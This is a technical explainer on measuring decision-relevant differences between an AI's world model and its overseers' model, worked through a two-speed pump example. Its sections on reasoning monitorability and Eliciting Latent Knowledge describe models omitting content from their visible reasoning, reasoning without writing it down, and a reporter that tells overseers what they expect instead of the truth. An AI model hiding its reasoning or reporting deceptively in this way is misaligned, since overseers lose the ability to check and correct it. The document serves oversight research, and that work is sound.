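# Measuring which differences between world models matter for decisions

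## World models, decisions and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn to act well from rewards. Many such systems rely on a world model, which takes a situation and a candidate action and predicts what will happen next and how much reward will come with it. People have similar models. An engineer who supervises an automated plant, for example, has beliefs about what will happen when a valve opens, and those beliefs may not match the controller's forecasts.

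Two models of the same world can disagree in thousands of places. The decision-relevant differences are those that change which action is best or how much harm follows from it. The rest are harmless, at least for the options and values under discussion. An accuracy score will not separate the two kinds, because accurate prediction need not lead to good decisions, which researchers call objective mismatch. Reinforcement learning offers better tools for separating them, all of which use the same few terms.

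In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six research objects now called "world models", from simulators that take actions as input to video generators and engines for making synthetic training data. On what they call the narrow reading, a world model predicts what would happen if the agent took a given action, and how good that would be. On the broad reading, anything that predicts or generates future states qualifies. Only the narrow reading is useful here, because a model that cannot compare two actions gives no grounds for choosing between them. Yu and colleagues also warn that a model can predict well for the behaviour in its training data and still be wrong about the alternatives. For example, logs from a pump that its operators always ran slowly contain no data on how often it breaks at full speed.

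### The vocabulary, on one pump

That pump is the example from here on. It has two speeds. On "fast" it earns 1.0 per step, but with probability p it fails for good at the end of the step. On "slow" it earns 0.9 per step and never fails. A failed pump earns nothing, ever. (Students of the subject may recognise a relative of the robot car in course slides on edX, which earns double for going fast and may overheat.)

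Problems like this can be described mathematically as Markov decision processes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A *state*, s, is a situation the system can be in. The pump has two states, working and failed. An *action*, a, is an option available in a state, here fast or slow. The *transition model*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. For the pump, P(failed | working, fast) = p and P(failed | working, slow) = 0. The *reward*, r(s, a), is what the action earns immediately, so r(working, fast) = 1.0 and r(working, slow) = 0.9.

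"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The example therefore treats a pump that has run fast for a hundred steps as no more worn than a new one, which is unrealistic but simplifies the calculations.

Authors differ on whether the "model" includes rewards as well as transitions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for both together. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, use it only for transitions. The wider usage is more convenient when comparing an AI with the people who oversee it, because a disagreement about rewards can change a choice just as a disagreement about what happens next can. Below, "world model" covers both rewards and transitions unless stated otherwise.

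A *policy*, π(s), is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. For the pump, only two policies are worth considering, always fast and always slow. Other policies can mix the two speeds or choose between them at random, but in any problem of this kind at least one non-random policy is optimal from every state.

Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. With the pump's discount of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a second interpretation, in which the agent has an independent chance of 1 − γ at every step of dropping into a "death" state with no reward. For the pump, this is like a 10% chance at each step that the plant closes. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how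 many steps ahead count. For the pump it is 10, which in the second interpretation is the average number of steps before the plant closes.

The *value* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its future rewards, according to a given model:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s and following π.

For always slow this is 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which comes to 0.9 × 10, or 9.0. For always fast the pump must also survive. The chance that it is still working, in a plant that is still open, shrinks by a factor of 0.9(1 − p) at each step, so the sum becomes

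V(working) = 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)).

That is 9.17 when p is 1%, 6.90 when p is 5% and 3.57 when p is 20%. Setting the formula equal to 9.0 gives the break-even point, p = 1/81, or about 1.2%. Fast is a better policy than slow only when p is below that point.

The curve is steep when p is low. Raising p from 1% to 2% lowers the value of fast by 0.70, while raising it from 20% to 21% lowers the value by 0.11. The same one-point disagreement therefore changes the value about six times as much when the pump is reliable, because a breakdown then loses a longer run of future earnings.

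One more definition is needed, and it is the one on which the later mathematics leans most. The *Bellman operator* of a policy, T, is a one-step lookahead. It takes any guess v at the values of the states and returns a revised guess:

(Tv)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′), summing over the next states s′.

The operator revises the worth of a state to the reward now plus the discounted average worth of the states the action leads to. For the fast policy with p at 1%, starting from a guess of zero everywhere, the operator returns 1 for the working state. Further applications give 1.89, then 2.68, and so on up towards 9.17. The true values are the only guess that the operator leaves unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that each application shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, so the procedure converges from any starting guess.

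The world model enters the calculation only through the operator, since P and r appear in its formula and nowhere else. A difference between two models can therefore affect a value only by changing what the operator returns. Grimm and colleagues conclude from this that two models should count as different only if the operator returns different results for the policies and functions that someone will actually use.

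### The AI's model, the overseers' model and the world

A pump has a true failure rate, the AI that runs it has an estimate of that rate, and the people overseeing the AI have their own estimate. It's easy to confuse these, usually by treating the overseers' estimate as the true rate.

The technical literature makes this mistake easy, because most of it compares a learned model with the true world. Any difference is then the learned model's error. The same formulas can measure the distance between an AI's model and its overseers' model, since they don't require either model to be true, but they can't determine which model to believe.

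The overseers' model is what the people supervising an AI believe will follow from its actions. It may be written down, as in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), where a verifier uses an explicit world model to check the AI's policy against a safety specification. More often the model is implicit in people's judgements, and it can be mistaken. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) observe in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that people act on simplified internal models of how things move, which is why they hit tennis balls into the net and skid on ice. A choice that looks foolish in the real world may be close to the best one according to the person's own model.

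Mistaken beliefs about what has already happened also do harm. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators, watching on video, sometimes believed the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

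Hurricane Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026, shows that an AI model can be right when it disagrees with conventional ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. By September, DeepMind's track forecasts had beaten even the US National Hurricane Center's official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026). Scoring the AI model by its agreement with the official forecast would therefore have penalised it for being more accurate. But a season's average doesn't establish which forecast will be right for the next storm, so the people deciding which coast to evacuate still have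 to choose between them.

The AI's model can also be the faulty one, and optimisation then adds a hazard because it selects for actions whose reward the model overestimates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe how an agent that maximises reward under an imperfect model may find behaviour that does well in simulation and badly in reality. If the AI's estimate of p is too high, it runs the pump slowly and forgoes a little income. If the estimate is too low, the error leads it to run the pump fast, and the pump breaks.

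All of this can hold even when the AI and its overseers want the same things. Everyone at the pump, for example, wants it to earn as much as possible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a human and an AI with the same preferences may still decide differently if they hold different beliefs about the world.

Experience will not always settle who is right. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that watching an agent at work, for any number of episodes, can fail to show whether a poor result came from its world model or from its way of choosing. The missing facts may concern actions the agent never tried. In the pump example, if the overseers insist on running the pump slowly, it never fails, and nobody learns anything about p. Running it fast does produce evidence, but each step adds only a little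 and risks a failure. A pump that has a 5% chance of failing at each fast step still has a 36% chance of getting through twenty of them, so even twenty fast steps without a failure would leave considerable doubt about p.

### Three disagreements about the pump

The later sections calculate each measure for the same three cases. In each case, the two models agree on everything not shown in the table.

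| | AI's model | Overseers' model | Best action, AI's model | Best action, overseers' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | p = 1%, fast worth 9.17 | p = 5%, fast worth 6.90 | fast | slow |
| Case 2 | p = 5%, fast worth 6.90 | p = 20%, fast worth 3.57 | slow | slow |
| Case 3 | indicator lamp always green | indicator lamp always red | the same in both | the same in both |

In **Case 1**, the overseers' estimate of 5% and the AI's estimate of 1% differ by four percentage points. This difference reverses the choice because the break-even rate of 1.2% lies between the two estimates. If the overseers are correct, running fast loses 2.10 of a possible 9.0. If the AI is correct, insisting on slow loses only 0.17. These losses are examples of *regret*, the value lost by following one policy when a better one was available, judged by a stated model. The regret from wrongly trusting the AI is about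 twelve times the regret from wrongly overruling it, and both can be calculated before anyone knows who is right.

Zhu and colleagues show that an error of any size in a learned model can make it recommend the wrong action. In their construction, two actions lead to either a good end state or a bad one. One action reaches the good state with probability 1/2 in both the true world and the model. The other reaches it with a probability slightly below 1/2 in the true world and slightly above 1/2 in the model, so the model prefers it. The loss in this example shrinks with the error. The loss is larger in the pump example because the same risk recurs at every step, and four points a step add up to nearly a quarter of the pump's value.

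In **Case 2**, the models differ by fifteen points, almost four times the gap in Case 1, but the difference doesn't affect which pump speed to choose. Fast is worth 6.90 in one model and 3.57 in the other, both below 9.0. An accuracy score would still rank this as a far worse disagreement than Case 1.

However, they can ignore it only while the options and rewards stay the same. Suppose slow earned 0.5 per step instead of 0.9, making it worth 5.0 in total, and neither model's predictions changed. In Case 2, fast would now be better under the AI's model and slow under the overseers' model, so the disagreement would become a reversal. In Case 1, fast would be better under both models, since its values of 9.17 and 6.90 both exceed 5.0. The gap in Case 2 also matters to anyone who has to run a pump on fast and order spares, because the average time to failure is 20 steps in one model and 5 in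 the other.

In **Case 3**, the two forecasts of the next state disagree completely about the colour of an indicator lamp. One gives green with certainty and the other gives red, so they have no outcome in common. Yet the colour doesn't affect earnings or failures, so "always fast" and "always slow" keep exactly the values they had. Zhu and colleagues also describe a counterpart to this case, in which a learned model predicts one feature of the next state with certainty but incorrectly, and every policy still has the same value in the model as in the true world.

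The difference over the lamp is harmless only if no policy under consideration depends on the lamp. If an operator's rule were to run the pump fast on green and slow on red, the pump would run fast in the AI's model and slow in the overseers', so the rule would have a different value in each model. A detail that is irrelevant in one task can also matter in another. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) uses a small gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent fetches a key and opens a door, with a colour marker that has no bearing on the reward. In a second task on the same board, the marker determines which of two goals is real, and the other goal becomes a hazard that ends the episode.

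## Writing down the AI's model and the overseers' model

The pump calculations began with two failure probabilities, 1% for the AI and 5% for its overseers. Such numbers are rarely available for real systems. An AI may run a pump well without outputting a failure probability, and its overseers may have only a feeling that running it fast is risky. Measuring the difference requires writing both sets of expectations as probabilities of the same outcomes after the same actions.

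### Getting probabilities out of the AI

An AI's model is easiest to write down when its planner uses an explicit learned model, because an engineer can query that model just as the planner does. For the pump, she could run the learned simulator 10,000 times, starting each run in the working state and applying "fast", and count the failures. If 100 runs fail, the estimated failure probability is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

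The counting gets harder when the model doesn't predict anything called "failed". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes observation-space models, which predict sensor readings, from latent-space models, which predict an internal code. If the model predicts camera frames, someone must decide which frames show a broken pump. If it predicts an internal code, the code must first go through a decoder, which adds errors. Even a perfect reading of the model isn't enough to predict what the AI will do, because a planner that searches only a few steps ahead may choose an action that its own model would show to be bad in the long run.

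Many agents have no separate model to query, but we can still infer one from their choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that take a goal as input and are reasonably good at achieving it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach state s, take action a, arrive next in state s′", or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

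The theorem also requires the environment to be finite, unchanging and fully visible to the agent, with every state reachable from every other. The pump violates the last condition because it stays failed once it fails. For this calculation only, we therefore assume that a repair crew can restart it.

The procedure then works like a series of bets. The engineer offers the agent two goals, both of which involve running the pump fast 100 times, with repairs in between:

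- start with "fast", and see at most k failures in the 100 trials;
- start with "slow", and see more than k failures in the 100 trials.

The agent can't influence how often the pump fails, so it does best by picking the goal that is more likely to come true. Its first action shows which goal it picked. The engineer repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and records the value k* at which the agent switches to "at most k". For an optimal agent, k* is the median number of failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, the agent switches at k = 1, and if it is 5%, at k = 5. Dividing k* by the number of trials gives the estimated failure rate. The engineer needs only the agent's first action in response to each question, so nobody has to run the pump.

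An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. Choosing "at most k" shows only that this goal's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the other's, so k* must satisfy

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ),

where X is the number of failures. With δ = 0 both right-hand sides are 1/2, which defines the median. With δ = 0.5 they fall to 1/3, and for a 5% failure rate the switch can come at 4, 5 or 6. An agent that achieves its goals only half as often as possible would therefore still give an estimate between 4% and 6%.

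In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ of a transition probability p satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with a hundred trials has depth 201. For an optimal agent and a pump failure rate of 1%, the error bound is 1.0 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. That is too coarse when the break-even rate is 1.2%. Every optimal agent facing a true rate between about 0.7% and 1.7% switches at k = 1, so a hundred trials can't show which side of break-even the rate is on. Guaranteeing an error smaller than the gap between 1% and break-even would take goals with about 1,800 trials. The procedure can easily tell 1% from 5%, but Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a limited horizon or a positive failure rate of its own may not need to learn low-probability transitions at all.

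The choices of an agent that cares only about the next state reveal even less. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that such choices put no bound on any transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, and it can know this without knowing how likely that action is to succeed.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents trained with between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the agents with the least training and 0.032 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, yet the average error still shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives. For the 500-step agents, however, going from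 depth 10 to depth 400 lowered the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. A likely reason is that these agents planned with their own learned models, which were hidden from the procedure, and it was recovering those models, including their mistakes.

To compare an AI with its overseers, we want to recover the mistakes in the AI's model. The theorem instead guarantees recovery of the true probabilities, which is possible only because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model by assuming instead that the agent does well according to that model. The procedure and the error bound stay the same. But overseers can observe success in the real world, whereas they would already need the agent's hidden model to check success according to it.

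Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *World Models in Pieces* why that assumption matters so much. If an agent does badly on a set of goals in the real world, someone can construct a false model in which the same behaviour counts as competent. So when a pump controller keeps choosing "fast" on a fragile pump, it remains unclear whether its model or its planning is at fault, as Zhu and colleagues pointed out.

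Their remedy is to certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, and to check the result against an outside reference for the true probability. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When sent to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. The method works well for auditing where an agent's planning is reliable. It is less useful in a dispute over p, because it needs a simulator, logs or a targeted experiment to supply the true value, which would largely settle the dispute.

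Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two other restrictions. Agents that act partly at random also reveal the transition probabilities, provided δ is below 1/2, and so do agents that can't see the full state. The second result requires goals that refer to the true state of the world, even though the agent may not be able to tell when it has achieved them. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Cifuentes also warns that the result may fail if slow success counts for less than fast success, as it does with a discount factor.

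### Asking a language model, or reading its reasoning

With a language model, overseers can take a shortcut and ask it how likely the pump is to fail. It answers in their own words within seconds, but the estimate that drives its actions may differ from the one it reports. The betting procedure can partly check for this. If the model reports 5% but switches to "at most k" at k = 1, it is not acting on the estimate it reported.

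Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can search that text for predictions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a valuable but imperfect opportunity for oversight that may not last. The latest tests support that concern. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some have weakened faster than they expected.

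The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that in the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. A student needs a few minutes at most to work out whether to run the pump fast or slow, so a model like this could make the whole comparison without writing anything about p.

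Recent models are also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI's finding covers only models explicitly told to omit something, and AISI gives no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use. A forecast that appears in the reasoning is therefore still useful evidence, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model made none.

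### What the overseers believe they saw

The overseers don't have a transition table either, only judgements about what they see. Lang and Forré describe a way to write these judgements down. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball is a useful example.

A trajectory, ξ, is the full record of states and actions, including whatever the camera missed. The person cares about a list of *features* of the trajectory, such as "the hand grasps the ball". The *ontology*, λ, maps each trajectory to a list of feature strengths, one number for how far each feature is really present. The person also attaches a worth, R, to each feature. The return of a trajectory is then

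G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω), summing over the features ω.

The evaluator doesn't see ξ, however. She sees an observation, o, such as a video, and forms *feature beliefs*, ε(o, ω), about how strongly each feature is present. Her feedback follows the same formula with beliefs in place of facts:

feedback(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω).

Lang and Forré assume that λ, ε and the feedback are known and that R is not. The task is to infer the return from the feedback. The following example uses invented numbers and two features, "grasped" and "hovering", where hovering means the hand is in front of the ball without holding it. The hand is hovering in both videos below.

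| | True strengths (grasped, hovering) | Believed strengths (grasped, hovering) | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from the front | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Video from the side | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

A training method that treats the first score as a judgment of what the robot actually did gives hovering a return of 1, and the robot learns to hover. Under the belief model, the 1 applies to what the evaluator thought she saw, so R(grasped) = 1. The first video doesn't constrain R(hovering), because her feedback on it would be the same whether she loved hovering or hated it. Lang and Forré call this remaining freedom in the return the *ambiguity*. The side view removes it, because there she recognises the hovering and scores it 0.

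In general, the ambiguity consists of every change to the return that can be made by changing R without changing any of the feedback. A belief model is *complete* when no such change is possible, so the feedback determines the return of every trajectory. This holds if each trajectory's true feature strengths are a weighted sum of the believed strengths in some set of observations. Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity. For example, if everyone already agreed that hovering is worth nothing, the front view alone would be enough to determine the return.

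The method can work even if the evaluator misjudges some observations, as long as it has an accurate account of her mistakes. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person scores four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Her feedback is compatible with a return that rewards security flaws. Adding a fifth block, in which she does notice a flaw, removes the ambiguity even though she still misjudges the earlier block. But anyone who assumed she had noticed the missed flaw would draw the wrong conclusion about what she wants.

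The forerunner of this approach, by Lang and colleagues in 2024, dealt with evaluators who see only part of what happens. As Lang and Forré restate it, the evaluator assigns a probability to every trajectory that might have produced her observation, and her feedback is the average return over those trajectories. Lang and Forré replaced these probabilities with feature beliefs because they think it unrealistic that people form distributions over whole sequences of states. In the pump example, twenty steps at two speeds allow more than a million sequences of speeds, before counting any breakdowns, and no plant engineer has a probability for each one.

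All of this describes beliefs about what an AI *has done*, but the overseers' model must predict what *would follow* from an action. Lang and Forré's definition allows for such predictions, because an observation may be a simulation shown to the person to probe her opinion. For example, an interviewer could show the pump's overseers a plan to run fast for twenty steps and ask how likely they think a breakdown is. Overseers who estimate p at 5% should answer 64%, and those who agree with the AI's 1% should answer 18%. People may well find that question easier than one about a single step. If their answers for ten, twenty and forty steps don't fit any one value of p, a single number doesn't describe their beliefs.

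### When the two models use different concepts

So far both models have divided the world in the same way, into "working" and "failed". An AI with a vibration sensor might divide it more finely. Suppose its model distinguishes smooth pumps, which fail 0.5% of the time per fast step, from vibrating pumps, which fail 6% of the time. One pump in ten vibrates and does so permanently. The overseers don't know about this distinction and call both kinds "working".

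A translator could map both of the AI's states to "working" and report the average rate, 1.05%. That average is correct and below break-even, so the overseers would approve running every pump fast. This is a bad mistake for a vibrating pump, because running it fast is worth 6.5 and running it slow is worth 9.0. The translation is accurate in the overseers' terms, but it omits the vibration, which is the one fact that should change their decision.

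So a translation has to preserve how states behave as well as their names. Starting from a state in the AI's model, we can predict the next step in two ways. We can translate the state into the overseers' terms and predict with their model, or predict with the AI's model and translate the result. If the translation is good, any difference between the two predictions is a disagreement about the world. If the translation merges states that behave differently, the difference may come from the translation instead. The translation must also preserve rewards and available actions. Bisimulation, covered in the next section, turns this requirement into a distance between models with different state spaces.

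Lang and Forré face a similar problem, since nobody has a list of the features that people use. They address it with *covering* models. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the other can produce. If a covering model is also complete, it gives the correct return even though the person's true belief model remains unknown. However, its ambiguity is at least as large as that of the true model. A model with thousands of features is more likely to cover a person's concepts, but learning the value of every feature may take many more observations.

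One way to establish covering is through a *linear ontology translation*, a fixed table of weights that turns the larger model's features into the person's features. For any trajectory, it must turn the true strengths of the larger model's features into the true strengths of the person's features, and the larger model's account of what the person believes into the person's actual beliefs, including the false ones. For the front view of the robot hand, the translation must give "hovering" when applied to what happened and "grasped" when applied to the larger model's account of what the evaluator thinks happened.

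Lang and Forré suggest building the larger model from the internal features of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which already map the internal activity of language models linearly to features that people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and they leave the experiments to future work.

### Why a translation may fail on new cases

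A translator trained on thousands of cases in which people know the answer may get every one right and still fail in a case where people would be fooled. In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about "inaccessible information", which a model may know but no available check would confirm. He developed the problem with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

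In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show, and people approve the AI's plans by watching the forecast video. A thief could fool them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the cameras. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since it has to model how the picture got there. So the engineers train a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

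Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds out what the predictor represents and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that. The two give identical answers as long as the people who label the training cases are right. When the picture is placed in front of the camera, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

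The robot hand example has the same structure. In Lang and Forré's notation, a direct translator reports λ, the true feature strengths, and a human simulator reports ε, the believed ones. λ and ε are equal wherever the evaluators are right, so no number of such cases can distinguish the two reporters. Wrong training labels make the problem worse, because only the human simulator matches every label.

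One reply is to prefer simple or fast reporters, on the grounds that simulating a person takes a lot of computation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu give a counterexample. If the AI's concepts are far enough from human ones, direct translation may take more computation than simulation, and the preference would then select the simulator. Another reply is to improve the labels by adding cameras or giving evaluators AI assistants, so that deceptive cases enter the training data with correct answers. For the robot hand, a side camera would probably reveal the deception, but it wouldn't help with a deception that also works from the side camera's angle.

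Lang and Forré's work suggests modeling the human error explicitly instead. If ε is known, the evaluators' feedback can be used as evidence even when it is mistaken. This seems sound for mistakes that someone already understands, such as the one caused by the misleading camera angle. For a new kind of deception, however, ε has to come from a model of how people would react, and checking that model is hard for the same reason that checking the reporter is.

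Richens and colleagues present extracting a model from an agent's choices as a route to a solution, because it should work better as agents become more capable, and supervisors are most likely to know less than the agent when the agent is capable. But the engineer has to name the states the bets are about, and if the agent learned what "grasped" means from video labels, its bets may be about what the video will show. In that case, Cifuentes' result on goals stated in observations applies, and the agent's choices need not reveal what happened to the ball.

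Overseers can also make the problem smaller by asking only about the outcomes that bear on the choice, not everything the AI represents. They can easily check whether a pump has stopped, and the vibration matters only because it predicts stopping. A translator that gets failure rates right for each pump is sufficient, even if it never explains the bearings. This seems the most practical of the replies, because it moves the questions towards things people can verify. But it helps little where the harm is slow, distant or hidden from every instrument. In those cases, all the available methods depend on a translation that nobody has been able to test.

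### What to share before comparing

Once the AI's model and the overseers' model describe the same thing, some apparent disagreements disappear and new ones appear. Three items need to match before any of the later measures are meaningful.

- **Actions.** "Fast" has to be the same speed in both models, for the same length of time. If the AI can also bypass a safety valve and the overseers' model has no such action, there is nothing to compare for that action until they have said what they expect from it.
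- **Outcomes of interest.** The AI's 1% may be the chance of permanent failure, while the overseers' 5% covers any stoppage. If a restart fixes four stoppages in five, the two figures agree. The outcomes should include every distinction that could change the choice, such as smooth and vibrating pumps.
- **Time scale.** Suppose the AI's 1% is per hour and the overseers' 5% is per day. Five per cent per day is about 0.2% per hour, so the overseers, who looked more cautious, in fact expect fewer failures. With a step of one hour, both rates are below break-even and the reversal in Case 1 disappears. The discount needs converting as well, since 0.9 per hour is about 0.08 per day.

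## Measuring distance: prediction error and bisimulation

Once the AI's model and the overseers' model describe the same actions, outcomes and time steps, the simplest way to compare them is to subtract one model's predictions from the other's. For each state and action, the *total variation distance* between the two predictions of the next state is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the possible next states can be listed, this is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. For the pump, the distance is 0.04 in Case 1 (failure rates of 1% and 5%), 0.15 in Case 2 (5% and 20%) and 1 in Case 3, where the models disagree completely about the colour of an indicator lamp.

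Computing these numbers takes very little arithmetic and no planning. But they are in units of probability, and the people at the plant care about earnings, so someone has to convert the numbers into value.

### How much value a prediction error can cost

The *simulation lemma* makes the conversion. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on how agents should explore. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions, over all states and actions, and let ε be the largest gap between their rewards. Then for every policy and every starting state,

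|V₁ − V₂| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) restates it in this form, but measures the prediction gap as 2δ.

The reward term is an error of ε at every step, over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The other term arises because, at each step, the models can send up to a share δ of the probability to different states. The values of those states differ by at most 10, the full range for the pump. Discounting this error by one step and repeating it over ten steps gives 0.9 × δ × 10 × 10, or 90δ, so the bound is 3.6 in Case 1 and 13.5 in Case 2. The Case 2 bound is uninformative because every policy at the pump is worth between 0 and 10.

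Lobel and Parr explain where the excess comes from. The usual proof adds a fresh δ at every step, as if all the probability were still in the same place in both models. In Case 2 that puts 15% of the probability astray after one step, 30% after two and 105% after seven, although there is only 100% to lose. They count the probability that is still in the same place instead. If the two predictions overlap by at least 1 − δ at each step, then at least (1 − δ)^t of the probability is still shared after t steps. After seven steps in Case 2 that is 32%, so at most 68% has gone astray. Adding up the discounted losses gives a smaller bound:

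|V₁ − V₂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For the pump, this bound is 2.65 in Case 1 and 5.74 in Case 2. No tighter bound is possible from δ, ε and γ alone, because Lobel and Parr construct two models whose values differ by exactly this amount. Their example is almost the same as the pump. In one model, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and in the other, it moves with probability δ to a state that gives no reward. So 2.65 is the gap in value between a pump that never fails and one that fails 4% of the time. The actual gap for "always fast" in Case 1 is slightly smaller, at 2.28, because the AI also expects some failures.

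The old and tight bounds almost agree when δ is tiny, because the old bound is the linear approximation to the tight one near zero. They differ widely over long horizons. With a discount of 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100, but for a disagreement of four percentage points the old bound is 396, while the tight bound is about 80. Lobel and Parr also derive a version for a fixed number of steps. A later section uses the tight bound to calculate how far ahead an agent can safely plan with an imperfect model.

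Neither version of the bound is useful for the lamp. Its δ is 1, so the old bound is 90 and the tight one is 9, the whole range of values apart from the first step's reward, even though the error has no consequences. The bounds are this loose because total variation distance counts every wrong state as equally wrong. Mistaking a green lamp for a red one scores the same as mistaking a working pump for a failed one. A better measure has to account for what happens in the states that the models confuse.

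### States that behave alike

Computer scientists who study concurrent programs had already developed a way to decide whether two processes behave identically, whatever their internal details. They call it bisimulation. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig adapted it to Markov decision processes in 2003. Under their definition, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, restate, two states are *bisimilar* if for every action they

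- earn the same reward, and
- have the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states.

The definition is circular, but a simple procedure avoids the circularity. It starts with all the states in one group and splits any group whose members earn different rewards. It then keeps splitting any group whose members move into the other groups with different probabilities, until no such group remains.

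Adding the lamp to the pump gives four states: working or failed, each with a green or red lamp. Rewards separate the working states from the failed ones. Both working states have the same probability of moving into the "failed" group under "fast", and zero probability under "slow", so neither group splits further. The two remaining groups don't depend on the lamp's colour, and nobody had to declare it irrelevant.

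The weakness of this relation is that it requires exact equality. If one pump fails 1% of the time and another 1.001%, they aren't bisimilar. Ferns and colleagues point out that the probabilities in real models usually come from experiments or estimates, so a tiny revision can make two equivalent states no longer equivalent. In a comparison between an AI and its overseers, the working pumps would count as different in Case 1, Case 2 and nearly every other case that involved an estimate. Engineers who verify controllers relax the requirement by allowing a tolerance, a method covered later under safety constraints.

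### From a yes or no to a distance

Ferns and colleagues, who first presented their paper in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and grows smoothly as they become less alike. In its simplest form the distance is

d(s, s′) = max over a of { |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(P(·| s, a), P(·| s′, a); d) }.

The first part is the difference in immediate reward. The second part, W, is the *Wasserstein distance* between the predictions of the next state. Think of each prediction as piles of sand, one on each state, with the size of each pile equal to the state's probability. Moving sand takes effort equal to the amount moved times the distance travelled, and W is the least effort needed to rearrange one set of piles into the other. The distances come from d itself. Moving probability from "green lamp" to "red lamp" takes no effort because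 those states are bisimilar, while moving it from "working" to "failed" takes a lot. Total variation distance would count both moves equally.

Since d appears on both sides of the formula, we compute it by setting the distance between every pair of states to zero and then applying the formula repeatedly. The distances converge to a single answer for the same reason as with the Bellman operator.

Ferns and colleagues prove that this answer limits how much the best achievable values can differ:

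|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′),

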